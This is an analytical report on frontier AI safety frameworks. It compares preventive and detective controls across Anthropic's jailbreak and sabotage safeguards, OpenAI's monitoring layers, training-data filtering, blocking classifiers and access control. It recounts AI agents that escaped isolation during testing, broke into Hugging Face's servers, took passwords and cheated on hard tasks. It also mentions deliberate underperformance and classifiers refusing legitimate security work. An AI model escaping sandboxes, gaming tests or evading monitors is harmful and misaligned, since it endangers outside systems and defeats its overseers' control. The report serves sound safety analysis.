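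The Forum is thus contrasting limits on what a model knows with safeguards on how people use it. "Post-deployment" safeguards include both blocking filters and later reviews, so the remark is not evidence that developers prefer detection to prevention. It also does not contradict Mengesha.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raise a deeper objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but the three writers speak only for themselves. In April 2025 they reviewed five frameworks, including versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that the companies have since replaced.

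Collman and colleagues compare a developer to someone crossing a minefield, who has to avoid the mines he can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones he cannot yet detect. Most of the frameworks attempt the first task, some make a start on the second, and the third is largely absent. Collman and colleagues point out that a capability evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because testers may fail to draw out an ability and a capable model may deliberately perform badly. They want companies to estimate the chance of missing a dangerous ability and to quantify the remaining risk.

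This objection weakens Mengesha's count. A deployment gate stops a dangerous model only if the evaluation behind it finds the danger, so much of what he calls prevention depends on detection. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that evaluations before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, then built new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring access to some users.

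### The removal test

A list of safeguards does not show which of them the company's conclusion needs. One way to find out is to remove some and see what is left:

1. Name the harmful event and list the controls that the company cites.
2. Remove the controls that act only after the harmful output or action, and ask whether the conclusion still follows.
3. Remove blocking classifiers as well, because people disagree about how to count them, and ask again.

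The test can show that a company's case depends entirely on a filter, but not whether the filter works well. It can also mislead when either of two controls would be enough alone, because removing one then makes no difference. It therefore helps to run the reverse test as well, keeping only the detective controls and checking whether they would support the conclusion.

### Anthropic's argument about weapons

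Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is an unusually detailed public argument of this kind. The harmful event it addresses is a person with a basic scientific education getting serious help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

Anthropic begins with how such a person would probably use the model. They would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so getting past the safeguards once would do them little good. They would need a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in the field, and it would have to leave the answers detailed and accurate. Such jailbreaks were easy to find for most models at the time. Anthropic therefore treats one that anybody can find with an internet search as the most important threat, and it relies on six measures against it:

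1. **Blocking classifiers** stop harmful requests and answers. In tests, red-teamers found very few universal jailbreaks, and those they found seemed to make the answers worse.
2. **Vetted exemptions** let customers with a legitimate need use the model without these classifiers, after staff have checked the organisation and its information security. Honest researchers then have less reason to look for a jailbreak.
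3. **Offline detection** uses slower, stronger classifiers to look for jailbreaks that people are already using.
4. **A bug bounty** pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. By Anthropic's calculation, the top payment for 50 hours of skilled work comes to $520 an hour.
5. **Threat intelligence** contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys, especially the keys of exempt customers.
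6. **Rapid response** means adjusting the classifiers to stop a newly discovered jailbreak, which Anthropic says it can often do in 1 to 10 days. A more fundamental weakness could take weeks or months.

From all this, Anthropic concludes that highly effective public jailbreaks will generally be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less".

This estimate depends on both prevention and detection. If U is the average number of days without a public jailbreak and D is the average number of days that each jailbreak keeps working, the share of days with a working jailbreak is D / (U + D). Better classifiers increase U, while quicker discovery and repair reduce D. For example, 45 clear days followed by 5 bad ones give a share of 10 percent. If Anthropic took 25 days longer to notice each jailbreak, the share would rise to 30 / 75, or 40 percent, with the same classifiers.

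The first removal takes away offline detection and any repairs prompted by what it finds. The bug bounty and threat intelligence are borderline, because both can reveal a jailbreak before anyone has used it to get help with a weapon. If they are kept, the estimate has weaker support but could still be about right. Without them, the estimate no longer follows, since a published jailbreak might keep working indefinitely.

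Even then, one can still conclude that universal jailbreaks are much harder to find than they used to be. Anthropic defines success in similar terms. It interprets its standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, and it says the safeguards need not be 100 percent effective. But it could not formally claim to meet the standard without detection, because the criteria include monitoring and rapid repair.

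The second removal, of the blocking classifiers, would do far more damage. It would leave Anthropic mainly with refusal training, and Anthropic acknowledges that public jailbreaks get around the refusals of most models. Most of the other measures would also lose their purpose, since trusted customers would need no exemptions and rapid response would have no classifiers to adjust.

The reverse test gives the same answer. With only offline detection, threat intelligence and the bounty, Anthropic could see people misusing the model but could do little to stop them. The argument therefore rests mainly on prevention, with detection needed to keep the preventive control working. Someone who classes blocking classifiers as detection would describe the same argument as resting on detection.

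How much the repairs matter depends on how long an attacker needs the model's help. If an attacker needs help for months, a jailbreak that works for five days is of limited use, and a quick repair prevents the harm. Anthropic thinks this case is more likely but admits that a user might instead get a good plan from the model quickly and carry it out alone. A jailbreak that worked for one day could be enough for that user, and a repair the following week would come too late. The argument would then depend almost entirely on the classifiers.

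Secret jailbreaks are another weak point. If an attacker finds a universal jailbreak and tells nobody, Anthropic expects that bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks publicly will also find it before the attacker has enough time to use it. This is plausible when many skilled people are searching, but it means the protection depends on people outside the company detecting the jailbreak. By contrast, Anthropic relies mostly on its security controls to prevent theft of the model weights, and these controls are mainly preventive.

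This report also partly addresses a claim Collman and colleagues made a month earlier, that protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within days or minutes of release. Anthropic had some evidence that its new classifiers were harder to jailbreak. But it declines to put a number on the risk of catastrophe, which it says nobody can yet estimate with confidence. Collman and colleagues consider such a number essential, even if it is a guess.

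### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could cause harm even if no user is malicious. Anthropic's reports on this risk concern sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

In its *Alignment Risk Update* of 7 April 2026, Anthropic judged the overall risk from the model Claude Mythos Preview to be very low. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models, monitoring of the training process, and this model's abilities in areas that matter for sabotage, such as reasoning in ways that people cannot read, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. A model that is bad at all three would presumably struggle to carry out a long plan unnoticed.

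Much of this evidence is about the model itself rather than about controls, which can work even if no one understands the model. Anthropic argues largely that the model is not inclined to misbehave, or at least is not capable enough to evade controls undetected. An earlier Anthropic risk report likewise separates claims about the model, such as its limited ability to carry out long software tasks, from safeguards such as security and monitoring.

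Without monitoring of the model in use, Anthropic's conclusion that risk is reduced can still follow, provided that readers trust the evidence about the model's tendencies and abilities. But that evidence comes largely from evaluations and from monitoring of the training, which reveal problems without stopping them. Without these as well, the conclusion has little support. Anthropic can still point to limits on the model's access and to training meant to give it good aims, but it needs evaluations to show that the training worked. The blocking classifiers in the ASL-3 report add little here, because Anthropic built them to stop requests about weapons.

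Claims about what a model cannot do also become weaker as models improve. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than its earlier models, better at getting around restrictions, and more often used with little supervision. The company therefore has to rely more on evidence of good behaviour and on monitoring. Anthropic says its monitoring and alignment assessment had both improved since the previous model. It also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and considered them tolerable for this model but not for much more capable ones.

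Confidence that a model poses little risk can depend on events after its release. Anthropic had called the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible". METR (2026), an outside reviewer, agreed but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

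A few weeks without incidents after release are useful evidence, but they could not have informed the decision to release the model. This evidence is also only as good as the monitoring, because successful sabotage might not look like an incident. METR's conclusion therefore depends partly on detection, since it relies on observation after release and assumes that people would have noticed a serious problem.

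Anthropic has since published a broader report, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's report covers the period up to 15 July and includes a model that the company had not released. For a model used only inside the company, the argument for reduced risk has to rest on monitoring, limits on the model's access, and evidence about its behaviour.

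### "And/or"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows either preventive or detective controls against sabotage. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz summarises what the company expects a strong argument to involve under version 3.0, including dividing up access inside the company, reviewing code, assessing the model's abilities, showing that it is not inclined to sabotage, and "monitoring and/or restricting behavior and usage internally".

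Because that last item joins its two measures with "or", a developer can satisfy it by watching the model without limiting what it can do. A company could let a model change its most sensitive code, read the logs later, and still satisfy this part of the list.

The flexibility is defensible in some cases. If a model makes a small change that engineers can easily reverse, finding and undoing it the same day may be as good as blocking it, and takes much less work than having a person approve every step. Monitoring is a poor substitute for a restriction when the action is irreversible, such as sending the model weights to an outside server. A better rule would allow monitoring to replace a restriction only where the company can show that it usually detects the action and responds before serious damage occurs.

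The wording is limited evidence, though. The same list includes divided access and code review, which are preventive if they keep a harmful change from taking effect. The list also describes what Anthropic expects a good argument to contain, not what any developer must do. Mowshowitz objects more to this lack of a requirement. He says that a company that promises only a strong argument also decides whether its argument is strong.

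### OpenAI's layers

On 18 August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI said that its approach to developing more capable models rests on "three reinforcing safeguards": monitoring, alignment and security. Monitoring is a detective control, in which programs examine the model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which can alert staff. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can quickly establish that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of that used to run the monitored models.

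The other two safeguards are preventive. Alignment training is meant to make harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, and security measures such as isolation limit what a model can access. But OpenAI's later statements suggest that neither is strong enough for the company to do without monitoring.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, adds blocking safeguards as a fourth layer. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), explains that OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages. The table shows the removal test applied to each stage.

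| Stage | Layers OpenAI mainly relies on | Left after removing monitoring and later investigation | Left after also removing blocking classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring | Isolation | Isolation |
| Use by employees | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Alignment and classifiers | Alignment |
| Public release | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | Alignment and classifiers | Alignment |

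At the research stage, OpenAI's argument clearly depends on detection. OpenAI says that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. In September, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, and monitors revealed the breach. Without monitoring, OpenAI would be relying on isolation, which has already failed twice.

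Monitoring alone would not be enough either. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. If they had it, the monitors would have to catch every harmful use of the connection. Some of the monitoring also pauses the work automatically if a model reaches the internet. This detects the escape rather than preventing it, but it may prevent whatever the model would have done next.

According to 日本時事新聞, a model that employees are using can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so isolation no longer provides much of the protection. OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding agent to run Auto-Review, which judges whether an operation looks risky and, if so, returns it to the user. Auto-Review is a blocking classifier for actions, and it is preventive if the operation cannot proceed in the meantime. Without Auto-Review and monitoring,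 OpenAI would depend mainly on alignment training and on the evaluations meant to show that the training worked.

After public release, the threat also includes people who deliberately try to make the model cause harm. Classifiers can block their requests immediately, while investigators look for patterns across several accounts. The classifiers matter more when a single answer would be dangerous, but investigators may be the only ones who notice a campaign in which each request looks harmless.

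OpenAI also conducts a safety review between stages. According to EconoTimes, the company has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow time to meet its safety standards. The review has therefore had some effect on what OpenAI releases. Still, the layers together do not fully demonstrate that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

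### How the answer depends on the counting

Much of the disagreement about what companies rely on comes from how evaluations and blocking classifiers are categorised. An evaluation can count as prevention because it takes place before release, as Mengesha assumes, or as detection because it only reveals what a model can or tends to do. A blocking classifier can count as prevention because it stops a harmful answer, or as detection because it has to recognise the answer as harmful first.

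| Evaluations count as | Blocking classifiers count as | Arguments about misuse rest mainly on | Arguments about misalignment rest mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Prevention | Prevention | Prevention, with monitoring as an important support |
| Detection | Prevention | Prevention | Detection, together with isolation during research |
| Prevention | Detection | Detection | Prevention, though less clearly when employees use the model |
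| Detection | Detection | Detection | Detection, together with isolation during research |

Under the classification rule, a classifier that withholds an answer is preventive, and an evaluation is detective unless a gate depends on its result. This matches the second row, except for companies that are bound by their gates. OpenAI's reviews between stages have delayed models, so its evaluations are arguably part of a preventive control. The case is weaker for Anthropic's evaluations, because its promises to delay are conditional.

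For misuse, companies' claims of reduced risk depend more on prevention than their long lists of monitoring programmes, bounties and investigations might suggest. Most of the detective measures in Anthropic's weapons argument exist to find holes in one preventive control, so it would be unfair to describe that argument as a promise to notice the harm afterwards.

Misalignment differs from misuse mainly because the harmful event is harder to recognise in time. A request for help with a nerve agent usually looks dangerous when it arrives, and a classifier can stop it without knowing much about the sender. Sabotage by a model, however, may consist of a hundred ordinary changes to a program, each of which an honest engineer could have made. The model needs permission to change the program in order to be useful, so every restriction on that permission also prevents some of the work the developer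 wanted it to do. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to allow the changes and monitor them.

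## How well do preventive safeguards block harm?

Companies' arguments about misuse rest mainly on prevention, so the strength of these arguments depends on how often preventive safeguards fail. Direct evidence is scarce because nobody can count the attackers who gave up or the attacks that succeeded in secret. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers or paid attackers try to defeat a safeguard. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, partly because the pace of development makes it hard to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions.

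GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey that the research group SAIF also published, covers five practices: training data filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control, and pre-release evaluations. Blocking classifiers presumably belong under monitoring. The survey omits isolation, probably because it covers misuse by people, while isolation mainly guards against actions a model takes on its own.

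### Filtering the training data

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns from a large collection of text. Developers can remove documents on a dangerous subject beforehand in the hope that the model will never learn it. If this works, a user who gets past the model's refusals will get little information on that subject.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test of filtering hazardous material out of training data. The researchers used a language model to compile a list of terms from about 24,000 documents on biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. They searched every training document for these terms, and about 92 percent passed. The strict version of the filter discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents used in the last phase of training and restored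 those it classified as harmless.

This classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing power that went into training. The share should be even smaller for larger models, because training a larger model takes more computing power but filtering does not.

The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. They also trained some of the models with "circuit breaking", which leaves the knowledge in a model but disrupts its internal processing of dangerous topics.

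O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. A model that didn't know the facts could easily beat chance by always choosing the longest answer, which scored 46 percent when random guessing should score 25. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

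On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking reduced the scores a little further. The filter caused no apparent loss of general knowledge.

Filtering did much better than circuit breaking once the researchers tampered with the models. They trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing biology, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted the tampering. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on only harmless encyclopedia articles quickly defeated circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

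This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. As with stolen weights, the developer's classifiers and account bans do not affect someone who runs their own copy. Refusal training comes with the weights, but further training can remove it. Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Someone who wants dangerous knowledge from a well-filtered model has to find the material and train the model on it. Filtering may therefore be the only preventive control that lasts long after an open-weight model is released.

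The models in these experiments were small, and a much more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, far less computing than a well-funded group could use. Testing a model's factual knowledge also doesn't measure whether someone could make a weapon with its help.

Filtered models still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. The researchers argue that a person who can find such a passage could read it themselves. This argument is reasonable for a single fact, but less so when a model can search hundreds of papers and combine information from them. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

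O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could use this weakness by filtering the training data and then letting only trusted users connect the model to a database of the removed material.

Success with biology also may not carry over to other subjects. According to Bengio and colleagues, early evidence suggests that filtering prevents complex harmful behaviour, such as help with developing weapons, better than it prevents simple harmful behaviour, such as writing offensive text.

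Hacking is likely to be a hard case for a different reason. Knowledge about particular pathogens probably sits in a fairly small set of specialised documents, whereas hacking draws on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. Bengio and colleagues use hacking as an example of how safety and usefulness can conflict. A filter that removed everything useful to a hacker would probably also make the model worse at programming.

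Developers will probably be slow to learn how well filtering works, because they have to train a model on the filtered text before they can test the filter's effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with pretraining data as potentially powerful but expensive and prone to error, with slow feedback.

### Blocking classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block help with weapons. The developers start with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to permit and forbid. They use a language model to generate many examples of each kind, then train two classifiers on those examples. One screens the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. When a new threat appears, the developers can change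 the list and generate new examples.

Red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking this system. It increased the computing power needed by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers on the system's successor.

The successor judges each answer together with the request that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. To save computing power, it works in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's own internal activity:

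p = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here ψ is a long list of numbers that describe the model's activity at one point in the text, w and b are values learned from examples, and σ converts the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed ψ. The system smooths the scores over neighbouring words so a single odd word does not trigger a block.

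If the smoothed score exceeds a cut-off, the exchange goes to a second classifier that uses more compute, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. About 5.5 percent of traffic reaches this second stage. The system then allows most of it, so the developers can set the first cut-off low and catch more harmful exchanges without refusing many more harmless ones.

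Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to look for universal jailbreaks against four versions of the system. Each participant had to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

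| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, older system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design with separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
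| Two stages, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final version. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got all eight answers with half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four attacks did so against the older design, after 27 hours on average.

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. If the older design still added about 23 percent to the computing bill, the final version would add less than 1 percent. At that cost, a company has little financial reason to switch the classifier off or to screen only some of its traffic.

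The gain in robustness is less certain, because it is based on only one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The rates also compare one guarded system with another, so they do not measure what share of otherwise successful attacks the classifiers stop.

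The refusal rate also matters. At 0.05 percent, the system would refuse about 5,000 of every ten million requests, compared with 38,000 at the original 0.38 percent. These rates are averages over all users, and people whose honest work resembles an attack are refused far more often. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives an example from July, when the company was investigating a break-in to its own systems. It asked commercial AI models to analyse records of the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

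The red-teaming covered eight questions about weapons, so it cannot show how well classifiers work against cyberattacks, where a defender and a criminal may send identical requests. A paid participant who gives up after a few dozen hours is also not a good stand-in for a determined group. Skilled testers have since found universal jailbreaks for classifier systems, usually with considerable effort. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compares what it takes to find one in different models.

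A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may still give the attacker worse help. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifier design. Its accuracy fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one attack and 32 percent under the other. The researchers expect, however, that attackers could find methods that degrade the answers less.

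### Access control

Classifiers work poorly when the same request could come from an honest or a malicious user. Access control addresses this by basing the decision on who is asking instead of on the request. A programme for vetted customers should admit people like Hugging Face's investigators.

The strongest restrictions now apply to hacking. When OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable hacking model, in June.

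A company can restrict an ability by withholding the whole model from outsiders, or by releasing the model to everyone and reserving the ability for vetted users. The first way is stronger because outsiders can't send the model any requests. With the second, which OpenAI uses for Astra, the model everyone uses still has the ability, and only refusals and classifiers keep ordinary users from it, so the restriction can be no stronger than those safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The classifiers have to catch the remaining 8.5 percent.

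OpenAI's announcement contains no data on outcomes. To judge the vetting, an outsider would need to know how many applicants the company rejected, how many admitted applicants later misused the model, and how often attackers took over honest customers' accounts. The refusal rate provides none of this information because it concerns people without special access.

Vetting has error rates, like any detector. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 10 of them are malicious, and the company catches 90 percent of the malicious applicants while wrongly rejecting 5 percent of the others. The company would turn away about 500 honest applicants and still admit one attacker. That attacker would face weaker safeguards than an ordinary user, so a mistake in vetting can do more harm than failing to block a single harmful request.

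The benefit of restricting access also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon match OpenAI's models at finding and exploiting security flaws. If so, restricting access mainly gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers get the same capabilities. That could still be very valuable, though less so than preventing the attacks.

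### Isolation and the Hugging Face incident

A sandbox without internet access should stop every outside connection, whatever its purpose, so isolation does not depend on anyone recognising a harmful request or a malicious customer. The most informative evidence about how well isolation works comes from a failure, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, which left isolation as the main safeguard. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

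According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the isolation was supposed to prevent uncontrolled outside connections, contact with forbidden destinations, and network activity that staff could not see or trace to a model. The sandboxes were not completely sealed, because some tasks required software packages or web pages. OpenAI had tested this arrangement and considered it secure.

The agents got out anyway and searched other companies' systems for answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys for its production systems, and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models or datasets it hosts. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

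| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training, both without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of it, but the leaders who handled the July response did not learn how significant it was |
| 27 June | Caused unusual network activity during a hacking test | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI; staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
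| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI investigated, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI's report mentions no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI, which found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it the next day |

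Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI, whose models had caused it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems prompted the investigation that traced the break-in to its models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the earlier signals, and OpenAI agrees that some of them should have led to a faster response.

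The isolation stopped some attempts, but the agents were unusually persistent. If each attempt has a small chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and in this case the agents improved their chances by sharing what they had learned. A barrier that is adequate against a person who tries ten times may therefore be inadequate against software that can keep trying for days.

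Part of the remedy is to give models less reason to attempt a break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the break-in. OpenAI also found that one of the training runs behind the research model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. It now trains models to stop or ask for help when a task looks impossible. In a later simulation with very hard tasks and tempting targets nearby, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, although OpenAI designed the simulation around a failure that it already understood, and the next failure may look different.

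OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. In tests it ran afterward, the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. This result supports using those safeguards in internal tests as well, but the evidence is OpenAI's own. The safeguards also cannot be used when a test is meant to show what a model can do without them.

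After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on anything that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave engineers time to strengthen the research systems and test them by attacking them. Because a model cannot escape while it is not running, these measures were preventive for later training runs as well as corrective for the break-in.

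The new isolation rules address the main flaw in the old design, that getting past one service could open a way to the internet:

- Code written by a high-risk model must run in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.
- Two sets of network controls surround it, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, so that a failure of one should not be enough.
- High-risk work may not reach the internet directly or through another system. The exception is a service that supplies stored web content for specific tasks.
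- Neither a model nor a service it has taken over should be able to change its own network limits.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any shared service that could offer a way around the other controls.

These rules improve the design, but a well-designed control can still fail in operation. This appears to have happened in September, after OpenAI had introduced the rules, when a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. OpenAI had warned in its technical report that such gaps arise from human error and from combinations of seemingly unrelated changes. The report recommends that organisations use their own AI agents to attack their boundaries continuously, because a boundary that held last month may have a gap today.

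Other companies have reason to take the same advice, because the problem is not confined to OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained access to three organisations during testing. Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, an article about the training pause, also links to a report that the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks.

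## When does detection stop harm, and when does it come too late?

When an attack gets past the preventive safeguards, monitoring is the next chance to limit the harm. It averts the harm only if the monitor flags the case and a person or program then responds effectively and in time. Let r be the monitor's recall, and let q be the chance that the response to a flagged case arrives in time and works. The chance of averting the harm is then

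P(averted) = r × q

A monitor that flags 90 percent of dangerous cases averts only 30 percent of them if the response succeeds one time in three. Most figures that companies publish concern the share of cases flagged. How often the response succeeds depends on who is on duty, what they are allowed to switch off, and how quickly the harm unfolds.

### Slow and fast harms

Detection can stop harm if there is enough time between the first sign a monitor could notice and the harm itself to run the monitor, review the flag and act on it. If someone needs a model's help for weeks to grow a pathogen, there is time for all three steps. An agent may need only a second to delete a database, so a human reviewer can't stop it, however good the monitor is.

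Slow harms also give a monitor more chances to detect them. If it flags each dangerous conversation independently with probability r (its recall), the chance that it flags at least one of k such conversations is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>k</sup>. With a recall of only 30 percent, it would flag at least one of ten conversations 97 percent of the time. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because wording that gets past a monitor once will probably get past it again.

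Late detection is worth more when the harm builds up gradually or people can undo it. If a scam claims ten victims a day, stopping it after five days instead of 30 spares 250 people. But once a thief has a complete copy of a model's weights, it makes little difference to the theft whether the company notices the next day or the next month.

| Harm | Time it takes | Can anyone undo it? | What review after the fact can do |
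|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals run an investment scam with a model's help | Weeks or months | Partly, if banks recover some of the money | Spare later victims |
| A user seeks dozens of answers for a weapon | Weeks or months | No, but the worst harm comes at the end | Interrupt the project before it succeeds |
| An agent deletes a database | Seconds | Yes, with a good backup | Start the repair |
| An agent sends model weights to an outside server | Minutes to hours | No | Warn others and prevent a second theft |

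Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from models used inside the company. It also describes monitoring after the fact separately from "blocking interventions", such as sandboxes and reviews of code changes. These distinctions make sense because a review the next day offers little protection against an irreversible threat.

### Ten dangerous conversations among ten million

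Dangerous conversations are rare, so even a low false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day, and 10 of them are dangerous. Its monitor catches 94 percent of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. A second stage reviews everything the monitor flags. The traffic and the second stage's error rates are invented.

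| Step | Dangerous conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| The monitor flags | 9.4 | About 100,000 |
| The second stage keeps | 8.9 | About 100 |
| The response arrives in time and works, at a 50 percent chance | 4.5 | None |

Without a second stage, only about one flag in 10,600 would be real. If each flagged conversation took five minutes to read, the company would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight hours a day to find about nine dangerous conversations. Tired reviewers would probably start to dismiss some of the nine.

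The second stage therefore has to discard nearly all the false alarms and very few of the real ones. In the example, it clears 99.9 percent of the harmless conversations and keeps 95 percent of the dangerous ones. People then have about 109 conversations to read, which takes nine hours in total. Recall across both stages is 0.94 × 0.95, or about 89 percent.

Clearing 99.9 percent of these conversations is harder than clearing 99.9 percent of ordinary traffic, because the first monitor has already flagged them all as suspicious. Many might come from security researchers or toxicologists doing legitimate work. A second stage that analyzes the same text in the same way would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, so it needs more information, such as the account's other conversations.

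If the chance of a timely and effective response is 50 percent, detection averts about 4.5 harms instead of 8.9. Perfect detectors would raise that only to 5, while keeping the same detectors and raising the chance of a successful response to 80 percent would avert about 7. A company in this position would gain more from hiring people to answer alerts at night than from improving its classifier.

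*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a two-stage review that Anthropic carried out after Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during tests. The first stage searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of tests and training, for signs of internet access. It passed 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, to Claude for a closer look. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

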